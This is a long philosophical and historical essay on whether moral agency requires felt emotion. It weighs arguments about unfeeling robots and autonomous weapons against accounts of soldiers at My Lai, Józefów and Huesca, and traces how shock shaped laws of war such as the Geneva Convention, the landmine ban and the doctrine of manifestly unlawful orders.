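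In *Moral zombies*, Véliz (2021) argues that algorithms function like philosophical zombies and that neither could be a moral agent. A philosophical zombie is an imagined being that is physically identical to a conscious person but has no inner experience. It screams when it touches a hot stove but feels no pain. She holds that to understand what it means to inflict pain, one must know from experience what pain is. For an algorithm that feels nothing, "values" are at most items on a list, perhaps with numerical weights. In her view, such an algorithm cannot value anything, and so cannot act for moral reasons or answer for what it does.

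Véliz, whom Semler quotes, says that a competent moral agent must have a sense of what pleasure and pain are, but does not need to have felt every kind of pain. The operator meets this standard even if nobody has ever fired a missile at her, but an unfeeling machine would not, however much information it had about missiles.

### Building a moral agent without consciousness

Semler imagines engineers asking philosophers to help them build a robot that is a moral agent, by which she means something that can act for moral reasons and be responsible for its actions. The engineers can give the robot any ability except phenomenal consciousness. Semler goes through the abilities that a moral agent needs and argues that the engineers could provide each of them.

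The robot must be able to act, which on the standard view requires beliefs, desires and intentions. Semler argues that these need not feel like anything. For example, Kaitlyn believes that Switzerland is a country and so takes her passport to Zurich, but she has no special feeling of believing it. Thea wants a marker so that she can write on a whiteboard, and this desire may consist only in what it gets her to do. These examples show that particular beliefs and desires can be unfelt, but because Kaitlyn and Thea are conscious, they do not show that something could have beliefs without ever feeling anything. Semler's better argument is that the leading theories of belief define it by what it represents or does, without reference to feeling.

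The robot must also be able to use moral concepts accurately, combine them in new ways and tell a moral rule, such as the ban on shooting prisoners, from a convention, such as which cap to wear. Semler admits that an unfeeling robot would not know what pain feels like. But it could know that people in pain want the pain to stop, that pain changes how they behave and that causing it is bad. She thinks this knowledge is enough for the robot to work out its obligations.

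She replies that Rodogno asks too much. The blind woman has the concept of red even if she cannot draw every conclusion that a sighted person would. She can learn that blue calms people, and she might guess that red suggests anger because blood and fire are red. This reply seems right about judging. People often use a concept competently without grasping everything about it, and a court would not reject a blind witness's testimony that the traffic light was red if her device was reliable.

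Responding to moral reasons takes more than having moral concepts. Semler gives the example of Aleks, who can take a short path home and injure a bystander, or take a longer one and injure nobody. He has to recognise that the injury is morally relevant, count it as a reason against the short path, and be able to change his decision if the facts change. Semler argues that a robot could do all of this without feeling, because it only needs the information that someone will be hurt, and it doesn't matter how it gets it. Even a person can learn this by being told.

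In war, it also matters how quickly the agent gets the information. Semler concedes that people without feelings might find it hard to spot moral problems and act in time. If horror makes the operator look twice, an agent without it needs something else to do the same. A machine might well have something that works faster than horror, but Semler shows only that noticing without feeling is possible, not how fast or reliable it would be.

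Semler also answers Purves, Jenkins and Strawser. She says that if the trouble is that morality cannot be written down as rules, the problem lies in programming and not in a lack of consciousness. Her robot could deliberate much as people do, without a rulebook. If it believed that helping a stranger was right, wanted to do what was right and helped for that reason, it would be acting for a moral reason. The example counters the claim that a machine cannot act for a reason, provided that a machine can have real beliefs and desires.

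### Understanding what it is to be hurt

A person could follow a moral rulebook perfectly without understanding why its rules were right. Semler uses the philosopher Alison Hills's account to explain what understanding adds. Someone who understands why an act is wrong can follow another person's explanation and give one in her own words. She can also draw the right conclusion from the reasons, both in that case and in similar ones. The operator would show this understanding if she explained that the wounded man was no longer a threat, and then reached a different verdict about a wounded man who was still shooting. None of these abilities seems to require feeling.

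Véliz would say that something is still missing, but Semler replies that people understand many wrongs they have never suffered. Someone who has never been a refugee can see why it matters morally that another person is one. Similar feelings do not always help, either. Mel has often been sad, but a person with depression could fairly object if Mel claimed on that basis to understand what depression was like. And people can know that it is wrong to hurt an octopus without any idea of what it is like to be one.

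All the people in these examples have felt something, which is all Véliz requires. Semler recognises this and admits that her claim is partly speculative, because nothing now has moral understanding without consciousness. She wants her opponents to explain why knowing that pain is bad would not be enough for an agent that had never felt it.

A possible explanation is that someone who has been in pain has her own evidence that it is bad, while the robot has to rely on what other people say, as a reader might rely on Tolstoy's account of the execution. But a doctor who has never had a kidney stone can believe her patients, understand why they need relief and treat them well. Véliz's argument is therefore more convincing about how anyone could have discovered that pain is bad than about who can act on that knowledge. If nothing had ever felt anything, there would have been nobody to hurt and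 nobody from whom the robot could learn that pain is bad.

Semler relies on zombies too. A zombie works exactly as a human being does, so it would use moral words as people use them and explain its mistakes as well as they do. A zombie copy of the operator would also gasp at the sight of the boy, pull its hand back from the button and lie awake that night. It would have functional horror without felt horror. If zombies are possible, which many philosophers deny, this suggests that moral agency does not need felt emotion. It does not show that an agent could also manage without functional emotion, and an ordinary targeting system has nothing like functional emotion.

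Semler considers an agent that can work out what others feel but does not feel it with them. She thinks this ability would give the agent all it needs to reason about a moral decision. No such agent exists, so she has no direct evidence for this.

### Wanting to do right

An agent might understand that an attack was wrong and not care, but Semler argues that moral motivation can exist without feeling. She accepts that feelings often motivate people, who enjoy helping and feel guilty when they stand by. But she points out that most philosophers reject the view that people act only to get pleasure or avoid pain. People sometimes do something because it is right, or for another person's sake, regardless of how it makes them feel. Her robot could want others to be well off. It might even have fewer selfish desires than people do, since it would get no enjoyment from satisfying them.

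The conclusion does not quite follow, because a feeling can help move someone to act without being his goal. A father who runs into a burning house for his daughter may be driven by terror for her, even though he is not trying to make himself feel better. Semler accepts that an unfeeling agent would need some other source of motivation. Engineers could try to provide one, for example by designing a machine that gives great weight to the lives of civilians.

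Véliz would see that weight as just another number on a list. Whether it is more than that seems to depend on what the machine does with it. One machine might add up the numbers only after someone had labelled the boy a civilian. Another might search for civilians without being asked, question a commander who said there were none, and look for another way to stop the attack. The second machine would do much of what caring leads a person to do. If Véliz still denied that it valued the boy's life, no further test of its behaviour would change her mind, because she claims that valuing is partly a matter of feeling. The dispute about the right reason would then be over that claim, but a commander choosing between the two machines would still have good reason to prefer the second.

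### Companies and states

Courts fine companies, and governments demand reparations from other states. Companies and states feel nothing as a whole, so it might seem that people already accept moral agents without feeling.

Some philosophers think such groups are agents in their own right, because a group can reach a decision that most of its members reject. Christian List and Philip Pettit have studied how this happens. Suppose three officers must decide whether to launch a strike, and agree that it should go ahead only if the target is lawful and the expected harm to civilians is acceptable.

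| | Is the target lawful? | Is the harm acceptable? | Should the strike go ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Officer B | Yes | No | No |
| Officer C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the officers vote directly on the strike, they reject it two to one. If they vote on each of the two questions and let the answers decide, they approve it. The board then has a consistent position, reached by a reasonable method, but only one officer holds it. Officers B and C may both be appalled by the result.

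The political theorist Toni Erskine argues that some organisations can have duties and deserve blame. To qualify, an organisation needs an identity of its own that lasts over time, a way of making and reviewing decisions, and the means to carry them out. Most states and large companies meet these conditions, but a loose coalition of countries does not. Erskine points out that organisations that qualify are moral agents but not moral patients, which are beings that others have duties towards for their own sake. People have duties to a state's citizens, who can suffer, but not to the state for its own sake.

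The comparison is, however, a poor test of whether an agent needs feeling, because everything an organisation notices or decides depends on people who can feel. The board learns about the boy because an operator reports him, and an officer horrified by the report could argue with the others or resign. Semler recognises that her opponents can make this point, and does not rest her case on groups. The example of the three officers shows that a group's decision need not follow its members' feelings, but not what would happen if the members had no feelings.

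Erskine adds a third kind of agent, which she calls synthetic. A machine would qualify only if it could examine and revise the aims and rules its makers gave it, so that its choices were really its own. A naval gun that finds and shoots down missiles by itself falls far short of this standard, and Erskine says that no existing machine meets it. Although she rejects the idea that moral agents must resemble human beings, she doubts that a synthetic agent would share people's reasons for restraint in war. It would feel neither hatred nor fellow feeling for the enemy. It would also lack the hope of mercy in return, which has long been one reason for soldiers to spare prisoners. And people find the duty to limit suffering compelling partly because they know what suffering is. Erskine therefore thinks an agent could be capable of having duties and still be badly suited to those of a soldier.

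### Answering for a death

Semler imagines a zombie that has hurt someone and knows that it did wrong. It can explain why it acted as it did and what was wrong with the act, and it can offer compensation. She sees no good reason to deny that it is responsible merely because it does not know what being hurt feels like. She accepts that this will not convince philosophers who put emotions at the centre of responsibility. In their view, blaming someone partly means resenting what he did and expecting him to feel remorse. She also grants that some responses to the zombie would be pointless, such as praise meant only to make it happy. The same would presumably be true of punishment meant to make it suffer.

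Machines could still answer for their actions in a limited way. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that military robots will certainly make mistakes, so engineers should want them to recognise human expressions of blame and respond appropriately. A robot that could explain why it had fired, and that stopped firing in similar cases, would be more useful to an inquiry than a soldier who wept but learned nothing. The boy's mother might still want someone to be sorry. When a company apologises for a death, at least some of its employees can mean it. If the robot cannot feel remorse, she has to look for it in the people who built or deployed the robot.

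Those people may not think they have much to be sorry for. Erskine cites research showing that people tend to accept what a computer recommends without looking for evidence against it, and that they come to see the system as the one making the decision. A commander who thinks of the robot this way may feel less responsible for the boy's death than if he had given the order to a soldier.

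## What individual soldiers and killers reported

In *Humanity* (1999), the philosopher Jonathan Glover asks what normally keeps people from cruelty and why it failed in the massacres, bombings and man-made famines of the twentieth century. He finds three restraints. Sympathy is caring whether other people are miserable or happy. Respect for dignity is a reluctance to humiliate people or treat them as things. Moral identity is a person's idea of who she is and what she would never want to become. The drone operator might hold her fire because she pities the boy, because she thinks a wounded man deserves better than to be finished off, or because she doesn't want to be someone who kills children.

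In war, distance weakens sympathy, so bombing is easier than killing at close quarters. Mulvey's review *Humanity* (2001) describes Glover's account of the First World War, in which commanders had to keep suppressing their men's reluctance to kill. Any contact between the two sides, such as meeting on a holiday, reminded the men how alike they were.

Humiliation weakens respect. The Nazis made Jews wear a yellow star, and killers in many places have made what Glover calls cold jokes. *Men behaving badly* (Brittan, 2000) gives an early example from the French Revolution, when someone left graffiti where the condemned king would read it: "Louis takes a cold bath in the air". Glover thinks such jokes display power over the victim and ease the joker's conscience, because he is making light of the killing and showing off how hard he is.

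Moral identity fails when nobody thinks of the killing as his own act. In *Taming the Monster Inside Us*, an interview with Hulme (2001), Glover gives the bombing of Hiroshima as an example. The scientists could say they were only supplying a technology, and the airmen could say they were obeying orders. Their commanders thought they were carrying out the president's decision. President Truman wrote that he had deferred to a committee on whether to use the bomb. But the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, who advised the committee, later said they had assumed the politicians had already decided.

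Glover worries more about coldness than about rage. He told Hulme that the cruelty in people "is not usually raging sadism" but a deadening of their ordinary responses to one another. A chain of calm officials can destroy a city, which is far more harm than one enraged man can do to the people in front of him. Opponents of autonomous weapons have taken up this fear of cold killing. Glover also says that Soviet soldiers in Afghanistan and American soldiers in Vietnam, who were decent people at home, sometimes relished their cruelty, so he does not think that killers are always numb.

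Several critics think Glover relies too much on psychology. In an essay that Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews discusses, Allen Buchanan argues that Glover neglects how institutions shape people's moral beliefs. In the same collection, Roger Crisp wants a reason against cruelty that would hold whatever anyone felt. Glover replies that he cannot see how appealing to such a reason would help show that people have it. Schweiker (2003), in *Loose morals*, points out that Glover's book leaves out people such as Gandhi, Martin Luther King and the French Protestants who protected Jews, who all acted on religious conviction. He adds that religious traditions train people's sensibilities as well as their beliefs, so it may be hard to say which moved the rescuers.

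The London Review of Books' more hostile *Effing the Ineffable* argues that political crimes need political solutions, and that saying Stalin's and Himmler's human responses were "narrowed" explains little, because people may infer the narrowing from the murders. Glover can accept much of the first point, since he writes in *Humanity* that the political dimension "has to be central". The second is harder to answer, because a failure of sympathy cannot explain a killing if the killing is the only evidence of that failure.

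Glover mentions one piece of evidence that avoids the circular reasoning. The psychologists Samuel and Pearl Oliner compared people who had rescued Jews from the Nazis with a closely matched group who had not. The rescuers' upbringing had put less weight on obedience and more on sympathy. But it had also taught them to think for themselves, so the comparison does not show that sympathy made the difference. Another way to avoid the circular reasoning is to look at cases where someone reported what he felt as well as what he did.

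### Two men who held back

In *Looking back on the Spanish war* (1943), George Orwell recalls an early morning in the Spanish Civil War when he and another man crept out to a ditch near the enemy trenches at Huesca, hoping to shoot someone. A man jumped out of the enemy trench, probably with a message for an officer, and ran along the top of it, half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell did not fire. He had come to shoot "Fascists", but a man holding up his trousers "is visibly a fellow-creature, similar to yourself".

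Orwell's feeling was milder than horror. He says only that "you don't feel like shooting" at such a man. He doesn't say that shooting would have been wrong, and the law of war would have allowed it, because the runner was an enemy soldier who was neither wounded nor surrendering. Orwell had stopped seeing him as a target. This fits Glover's account well, but it also shows how much can depend on an accident, because if the man had been wearing a belt, Orwell might have tried to kill him.

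Orwell says he held his fire only "partly" because of the trousers. He was also a poor shot, the man was running a hundred yards away, and Orwell was thinking mainly about getting back to his own trench while the enemy watched the aeroplanes overhead. The feeling may have stopped him only because he had so little to gain by shooting.

On 16 March 1968, Hugh Thompson was flying a scout helicopter over My Lai, a hamlet in South Vietnam, in support of an American infantry company. His account, published as *Hugh Thompson*, begins with the bodies he saw everywhere. They were infants, women and very old men, with nobody of fighting age among them. He radioed for help for a wounded woman and marked her position with smoke. A captain walked up, nudged her with his foot and shot her. At a ditch full of bodies, some still moving, Thompson asked a sergeant to help the wounded. The sergeant said he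 would help them out of their misery. Thompson took this as a joke until one of his crew saw the sergeant firing into the ditch.

Thompson then saw a woman, an old man and some children by a bunker, with American soldiers nearby. He landed and asked the soldiers to get them out. The soldiers said they would do it with a hand grenade. Thompson told the soldiers to stay where they were, coaxed nine or ten people out of the bunker, and persuaded the pilot of one of the gunships covering him to fly them to safety in two trips. According to EBSCO's account, he had also told his crew to fire on any soldier who shot at the villagers.

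Thompson says he was shocked, and that the day was very sad and very "mad", but he connects the anger mainly with what came afterwards. He says of the moment he landed by the bunker, "I really don't know what was going on in my mind then." By then he had asked for help three times and seen the people he was trying to help killed, which gave him a good reason to go himself, whatever he was feeling.

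Thompson noticed the harm and acted before he was sure what he was looking at, and he became sure partly by ruling out alternatives. After his crew chief had carried a child, covered in blood but apparently unhurt, out of the ditch, the crew wondered how the people had got there. Thompson considered whether an artillery shell had hit them, but rejected the idea because villagers would have taken cover in their bunkers. He also rejected the idea that a shell had caught them as they fled. He then realised that soldiers had marched them to the ditch and murdered them.

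When the sergeant spoke, Thompson was shocked but also disbelieving, and he flew away. His response does not fit neatly with the idea that horror reveals a wrong at once. Taylor and Uchida suggest that horror is a response to harm too extreme to fit what a person had thought possible. If so, it may sometimes come with a search for a less terrible explanation. Thompson's search took time, and people were dying in the ditch while it went on.

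When Thompson got back, he told his commanders that if this was what was happening, they could have his pilot's wings. According to Digital History's *Summary of Peers Report*, which condenses the army's later inquiry under General William Peers, other pilots and crewmen confirmed his complaint. The brigade commander, Colonel Henderson, interviewed Thompson and then reported that the complaint had no basis. Thompson's anger got the facts to the officers, but the men who controlled the investigation wanted to suppress them, so Buchanan's point about institutions seems to apply here.

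### Sickened and still killing

Reserve Police Battalion 101 was a German unit of about 500 men, many middle-aged and from Hamburg. In *Ordinary Men* (1992), the historian Christopher Browning describes how the battalion was ordered on 13 July 1942 to send the Jewish men of working age in the Polish village of Józefów to a camp and shoot the women, the children and the old. Their commander, Major Wilhelm Trapp, had tears in his eyes as he explained the orders, and he offered to excuse any of the older men who did not feel up to the task. About a dozen stepped forward. The battalion shot about 1,500 people that day.

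In the first squads, each policeman walked into the woods beside the person he was going to kill and fired at point-blank range. Blood and fragments of bone covered the men's clothes. After a few shots, some asked their sergeants to let them stop, while others slipped away, hid or deliberately missed. Browning estimates that 10% to 20% of those assigned to the shooting got out of it in these ways and that the rest carried on. That evening the men ate little and drank heavily.

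Most of those who stopped shooting said afterwards that they had been physically revolted, and mentioned no moral or political principle. Browning thinks their revulsion may still have come from humane instincts that they could not put into words. It led some of them to leave the firing squads without any argument about whether the killing was right. But it did not save anyone in Józefów, because other policemen did the shooting.

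The authorities then found ways to reduce the strain on the men. The battalion mostly rounded up Jews and forced them onto trains to the death camp at Treblinka, so the policemen did not see them die. Auxiliaries recruited from Soviet prisoners of war were to do most of the shooting on the spot. At Łomazy, a month after Józefów, the policemen took over the shooting for a time because the auxiliaries were too drunk, but they no longer faced their victims one by one. Browning thinks this made the killing easier, as did habit and the fact that Trapp had not offered the men a choice this time, which spared them the burden of having made one. By the end, the battalion had taken part in shooting at least 38,000 people and deporting about 45,000 to Treblinka.

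A person who feels horror at an act feels both that it must not be done and that they cannot bear it. At Józefów, many of the men felt that they could not bear the killing, but that feeling did not lead most of them to conclude that it must not be done. If the only problem is that the killing is unbearable, someone can solve it by making the killing easier to bear.

Hannah Arendt describes a similar shift in *Eichmann in Jerusalem* (1963), her report on the trial of Adolf Eichmann, who organised deportations to the death camps. She thought the Nazi leaders had to overcome the "animal pity" that normal people feel when they see others suffer, more than their men's consciences. According to Arendt, Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, did this by turning the pity back on the person who felt it. Instead of thinking about the horrible things they had done to people, the killers could think about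 the horrible things they had to watch and how heavily their duty weighed on them.

On 4 October 1943, Himmler told SS generals at Posen, in occupied Poland, that most of them knew what it was to see a hundred corpses lying together, or five hundred, or a thousand. He said that they had endured this and, apart from some cases of human weakness, had remained decent, and that it had made them hard. His praise depended on their having felt revulsion, because otherwise they would have had nothing to overcome. Kant's grieving man also acts without the support of his feelings, but he does so out of duty, to help someone.

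In the same speech Himmler insisted that SS men must not steal even a fur or a watch from the people they killed. He had a moral identity, and Brittan points out that Franz Stangl, who did what he saw as his duty at Treblinka, had one too. This is a problem for Glover if moral identity is supposed to restrain cruelty by itself. Glover answers that a moral code cut off from ordinary human responses is "useless or worse". Himmler's listeners still had some of those responses, but he had given them a reason to be proud of ignoring them.

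Himmler's speech is evidence only of what he wanted his generals to think. The accounts of the policemen Browning studied are better evidence about the men who did the shooting, and many of them did not sound proud. The method of killing seems to have changed their behaviour more than any speech did.

### Huckleberry Finn and Himmler

In *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (1974), the philosopher Jonathan Bennett compares Himmler with Huck, the boy in Mark Twain's novel who helps Jim escape from slavery. Huck's conscience troubles him because he believes he is robbing Jim's owner, who never did him any harm. He sets off to report Jim, but when two men looking for runaway slaves question him, he lies to protect his friend. Afterwards he thinks he did wrong because he was too weak to do right.

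Huck and Himmler both had bad moral principles and felt sympathy that conflicted with them. Huck acted on his sympathy, while Himmler acted on his principles. Bennett adds a third man, the eighteenth-century preacher Jonathan Edwards, who defended the eternal torment of the damned and seems to have felt no pity for them. Bennett thinks Edwards's outlook was in one way worse than Himmler's, because Himmler at least felt that there was something to overcome. That may be true of their characters, but Himmler's sympathy did not help his victims.

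Bennett advises people to test their principles against their sympathies, and to be ready to revise the principles when the two conflict. He does not advise them always to follow their sympathies. A parent has to give a child painful treatment even when the child screams, and sympathy can fade when people are tired or frightened, so they need principles to fall back on. A policeman at Józefów who took Bennett's advice would have treated his nausea as a reason to question his orders.

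In *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003), the philosopher Nomy Arpaly argues against Bennett that Huck helps Jim for the right reason, even though Huck thinks he is doing wrong. In her view, Huck has learned over days on the raft to see Jim as a person like himself, although he would not put it that way and his stated beliefs deny it. Bennett treats Huck's sympathy as a feeling that happens to favour the right act, so Huck seems to do right by luck, much as Kant's kind man does before his grief.

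Arpaly's reading explains why people admire Huck but would not admire a boy who lied to the slave-hunters because he was in a good mood. It would also fit Orwell, who says he saw a fellow creature before he says what he felt like doing. If she is right, Huck's conflict is between what he has understood and what others have taught him, rather than between feeling and judgement. That weakens the claim that he needed sympathy at the moment of decision, though he may have needed it on the raft to get to know Jim.

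### Revenge at My Lai

Bennett compares people whose principles are bad, but a soldier can also have a sound principle and feelings that conflict with it. The men of Charlie Company, whom Thompson confronted at My Lai, seem to have been ordinary. Stars and Stripes reports that officials had wondered whether the company had an unusual number of poor soldiers, and that General Peers went through the men's personnel files and found them "about average".

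But they had lost friends. According to PBS, two platoons walked into a minefield on 25 February 1968, which killed three men and wounded a dozen or more, and on 14 March a booby trap killed George Cox, a popular sergeant. The company held his funeral service the evening before the assault. According to Famous Trials, the soldiers had revenge on their minds, and after the service their captain, Ernest Medina, briefed them on the assault. The Peers inquiry found that his briefing added "a revenge element" to the orders.

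Charlie Company met no resistance. Digital History reports that its men killed at least 175 to 200 people, of whom the inquiry could confirm only three or four as enemy fighters. These figures come only from American witnesses, and other evidence suggested that more than 400 people died in the whole area.

The men who took revenge were angry because they cared about their dead friends. Some of them may have felt more for Cox than Orwell felt for the man with the trousers, but they did not extend that feeling to people outside their company. Thompson was also angry that day, but about the villagers. He says his unit was based about sixty miles away and had little contact with the ground troops, so he probably did not share their grief or loyalties. He also saw the killing from the air, while the men who did it stood beside their victims. Glover says distance can weaken sympathy for victims,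 but perhaps it also weakens loyalty to comrades.

The killing had causes besides anger. The inquiry also found, in findings that Famous Trials reproduces, that Medina had wrongly told the soldiers that nearly all the civilians would have gone to market by seven in the morning, and that anyone who remained would be an enemy or a sympathiser. It concluded that this contributed directly to the killing. The false information might explain why men opened fire as they came in, but it hardly explains why they rounded up 70 or 80 people, took them to a ditch and shot them. The journalist Seymour Hersh, whom Famous Trials quotes, wrote that even before Cox's death many in the company had fallen into "an easy pattern of violence", which included beating unarmed civilians.

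The killing in the ditch is also hard to place in Glover's contrast between rage and coldness. Men who may have been furious at eight o'clock were still guarding and shooting prisoners well into the morning. The second platoon had killed at least 60 or 70 people when it was ordered to stop at around 9.20, and it promptly complied. The first platoon went on until perhaps 10.30, when the order was repeated, but by then it had finished its sweep. Nothing in the inquiry's findings suggests that the second platoon had begun to pity the villagers. Its men had come to the village partly out of obedience, and an order was enough to stop them.

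### What witnesses can establish

Revulsion can stop a person from killing, as it did the men who asked to leave the firing squads at Józefów, but others felt it and carried on. Even if these accounts are wrong about how many people did either, they establish that both happen. They are less reliable about causes, because a witness may not know what moved him. Thompson admits that he doesn't know what moved him. When the army questioned him two years after My Lai, he had blocked out the whole incident and at first had no idea what the questions were about.

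Some witnesses have good reasons to misreport what they felt. Browning relied on interrogations of 210 former members of the battalion, and about 125 of these were detailed enough to be useful. Interrogators working for German prosecutors had questioned the men in the 1960s, twenty years after the killings. A man who said he had been sick sounded better than one who said he had got used to killing. He also avoided accusing his old comrades, which he might have done if he had said he refused on principle.

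Other witnesses say nothing. A second American company killed as many as 90 civilians at another hamlet on the morning of the My Lai massacre. The Peers inquiry believed that only ten of its men had directly taken part. Two had since died, and the other eight refused to testify or claimed not to remember. Many men in the two companies had committed no crime, but none of them reported what had happened. Some may have been horrified and afraid to speak, and others may not have cared, but we can't tell which from their silence.

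How a case turns out also affects who hears about it. The U.S. Department of Defense records that fellow officers shunned Thompson for years as a turncoat, before he and his crew received the Soldier's Medal and he lectured at military academies. If the soldiers at the bunker had ignored him, he would have been just as shocked, but perhaps few people would now know his name. Listeners also choose what to believe. Orwell noticed that people accepted stories of enemy atrocities and dismissed stories about their own side without looking at the evidence. He knew people who had believed every report of Japanese crimes at Nanking in 1937 but refused to believe the same reports from Hong Kong in 1942.

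For these reasons, nobody can work out from such accounts how often feeling stops a soldier. Orwell thought that what happened to him at Huesca happens "all the time in all wars", but most men who lower a rifle never write about it, and the man they spared seldom knows. To estimate a rate, researchers have to ask large numbers of soldiers the same questions, including those with no story to tell, as army surveys of misconduct have tried to do.

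## How the rules of war changed, and what shock had to do with it

A soldier who can't bring himself to shoot spares the person in front of him. If horror also changes the rules of war, it may protect people whom no soldier pities. The first Geneva Convention, the ban on landmines and the duty to refuse criminal orders all followed events that shocked people, but it is less clear how far the shock caused them.

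It also depends on what counts as progress. The rules might improve, soldiers might obey them more often, fewer people might suffer, or people might come to care about more of the victims. Each can happen without the others. Governments agreed in 1864 to look after wounded enemies, but the war that began fifty years later killed millions of soldiers. An army's record of obedience can improve because its lawyers interpret the rules more loosely. The number of victims can fall because a weapon goes out of use, without anyone caring more about them.

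### Solferino and the first Geneva Convention

On 24 June 1859, a French and Piedmontese army ran into an Austrian one near Solferino, in northern Italy. Together they had more than 300,000 men, and neither had realised the other was so close. According to *Birth of an idea* (Bugnion, 2012), fifteen hours of fighting left 6,000 dead and nearly 40,000 wounded. The French army had four vets for every thousand horses but only one doctor for every thousand men. It had left most of its doctors behind for lack of transport, and 169 tonnes of dressings went back to France in unopened crates.

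Henry Dunant, a businessman from Geneva, arrived that day in the nearby town of Castiglione. He hoped to see the French emperor, Napoleon III, about a debt-ridden company in Algeria, although he later claimed that concern for the wounded had brought him to Italy. More than 9,000 wounded men ended up in the town. Dunant spent three days and nights washing wounds, fetching water and taking down last words, and he urged the local women to treat both sides alike. He then went to the French headquarters, where he pleaded for his company without success. He also asked the French to release captured Austrian doctors. They released them, though their own surgeon-general had taken similar steps. By mid-July Dunant was back in Geneva, and he soon returned to his Algerian business.

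Bugnion points out that other helpers worked just as hard as Dunant and nobody remembers them. People remember Dunant because he wrote *A Memory of Solferino* (1862). The book opens like other war books of the time, with flags and bugles, but then the sun rises on a field of corpses. Dunant goes on to describe the overcrowded church at Castiglione and surgeons amputating limbs without anaesthetic. He ends by proposing that countries form societies of trained volunteers in peacetime, and that governments agree on an international principle as a basis for those societies. He sent the book to monarchs, ministers and generals, and many replied with support. Charles Dickens printed long extracts in his magazine.

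Horror and pity probably explain why Dunant stayed with the wounded when he had urgent business elsewhere, and why his book moved people, but they do not explain why the treaty came when it did. Europeans had seen slaughter on this scale at Waterloo in 1815, and a Swiss countess had raised money for the wounded during the Crimean War of the 1850s. Neither led to a treaty. Solferino also appalled Napoleon III, and he feared the long sieges that lay ahead. He made a quick peace and abandoned his Piedmontese ally, while Dunant went on to propose rules for future wars.

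Dunant's proposals became a treaty through committee work. In February 1863 Gustave Moynier, who led a welfare society in Geneva, put them to its members. They appointed a committee of five, including a general and two doctors, which became the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). By the ICRC's account, the committee reasoned that officers would reject volunteers they could not tell from ordinary civilians, and that the volunteers would need protection from the fighting. It therefore proposed an emblem and neutral status for medical staff. In August 1864, delegates from a dozen countries adopted the first Geneva Convention, which obliged armies to care for wounded soldiers of either side and made ambulances and military hospitals neutral.

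Governments gave up little by agreeing to the Convention, which did not forbid any war or weapon. Each government had soldiers who might end up wounded in enemy hands, and volunteers would do work that army doctors could not manage. A minister unmoved by Dunant's book could still have recommended signing. But without the book, the committee would not have had the proposals it met to study.

### The ban on landmines

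An anti-personnel mine explodes when someone steps on it or comes near it, and it can still do so decades after a war. In 1992 six organisations, some of which had treated amputees or fitted them with artificial limbs in countries such as Cambodia, founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines. In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, challenged other governments to return to Ottawa by the end of 1997 to sign a ban, and 122 did so that December.

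The best-known pictures from the campaign show Diana, Princess of Wales, walking through a minefield in Angola in January 1997, three months after Axworthy's challenge. The pictures may have won the ban more support, but they cannot have started the negotiations.

The campaigners also had a military argument. In 1996 the ICRC argued, in a study reviewed by serving and retired officers, that mines had seldom made much difference to the outcome of a war. Governments that disagreed, including those of the United States, Russia and China, did not sign the treaty. As in 1864, people who had seen the injuries worked with an organisation and a sympathetic government, and most of the countries that signed expected to lose little.

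Self-interest explains less of the mine ban than of the Geneva Convention, which protected the soldiers of the countries that signed it. Mines mostly hurt civilians in poor countries. Canada had few minefields of its own, so its effort to ban mines suggests that concern had widened to include people in other countries.

Recorded casualties from mines and other leftover explosives fell from about 9,000 in 1999 to fewer than 4,000 in 2013 but have since risen, according to Landmine Monitor, the campaign's research project. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they were leaving the treaty because of the threat from Russia. Mine injuries to children were no less shocking than in 1997, but these governments now thought they might need mines.

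### Feeling in the law itself

The law of war also mentions conscience directly. At the Hague peace conference of 1899, governments could not agree on how to treat civilians who took up arms against an occupying army. The Russian delegate, Fyodor Martens, proposed a clause that left people in cases the treaty did not cover under the protection of established custom, "the laws of humanity" and the requirements of "the public conscience".

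Lawyers still disagree about the effect of the Martens clause. Some think it can by itself make a weapon or tactic unlawful, while others think it means only that governments should not treat the absence of a rule as permission. Public conscience, which the clause invokes, is also not the same as public feeling, because people can reach a moral verdict after calm thought. Campaigners against autonomous weapons now rely on the clause.

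An Israeli court was more explicit about feeling after a massacre on 29 October 1956. On the eve of a war with Egypt, Major Shmuel Malinki of the Border Police told his officers to enforce an unusually early curfew on several Arab villages and to kill anyone who broke it. Many villagers were out at work and did not know about the curfew. At Kafr Qasim, the police shot people as they came home. The Conversation's *Remembering the Palestinians murdered at Kafr Qasim six decades ago* puts the death toll at 49, including 23 children, though JTA's *Israel Military Tribunal Sentences Eight Policemen for Killing Arabs* gives 43.

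Military censors tried to keep the massacre out of the newspapers. Akevot, an Israeli research institute, describes how the political activist Latif Dory took statements from wounded survivors in hospital and published them, and how the member of parliament Tawfik Toubi sent an account to hundreds of people. There was an uproar, but some citizens wrote to their leaders that the policemen should not stand trial because they had followed orders.

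In October 1958 the District Military Court for the Central District, with Judge Binyamin Halevy presiding, convicted eight of the eleven defendants. It said that a warning should fly above a manifestly unlawful order "like a black flag". Its illegality must pierce the eye and revolt the heart, provided that the eye is not blind "and the heart is not stony and corrupt". The Military Court of Appeal later adopted these words. The text in Nizkor's *Judgment in the Trial of Adolf Eichmann* confirms this origin, although Just Security's *The Legal Takeover of the Manifestly Unlawful Order Doctrine in Israel* credits the Supreme Court. *Black Flag at a Crossroads* (2013) argues that the doctrine grew out of a bitter struggle between the two main lawyers in the courtroom as well as the judge's revulsion.

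The courts stated the new rule more clearly than they enforced it. According to Akevot, the appeal judges reduced Malinki's sentence to 14 years and those of the lower ranks to as little as three. A separate court tried Colonel Issachar Shadmi, who had ordered the curfew. It acquitted him of the killings and fined him ten cents for exceeding his authority.

### Obvious illegality and revulsion

In *Missing in Action*, Bassok (2016) argues that courts and scholars have confused two tests for a manifestly unlawful order. Under what might be called the obviousness test, a soldier must refuse an order if any reasonable soldier would work out that it was illegal. Under the revulsion test, he must refuse if the order is morally repulsive, which he recognises by a gut feeling. The tests usually give the same result, but they differ if, for example, a major tells his driver to break the speed limit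 to get back for a routine activity. That order is obviously illegal but revolts nobody.

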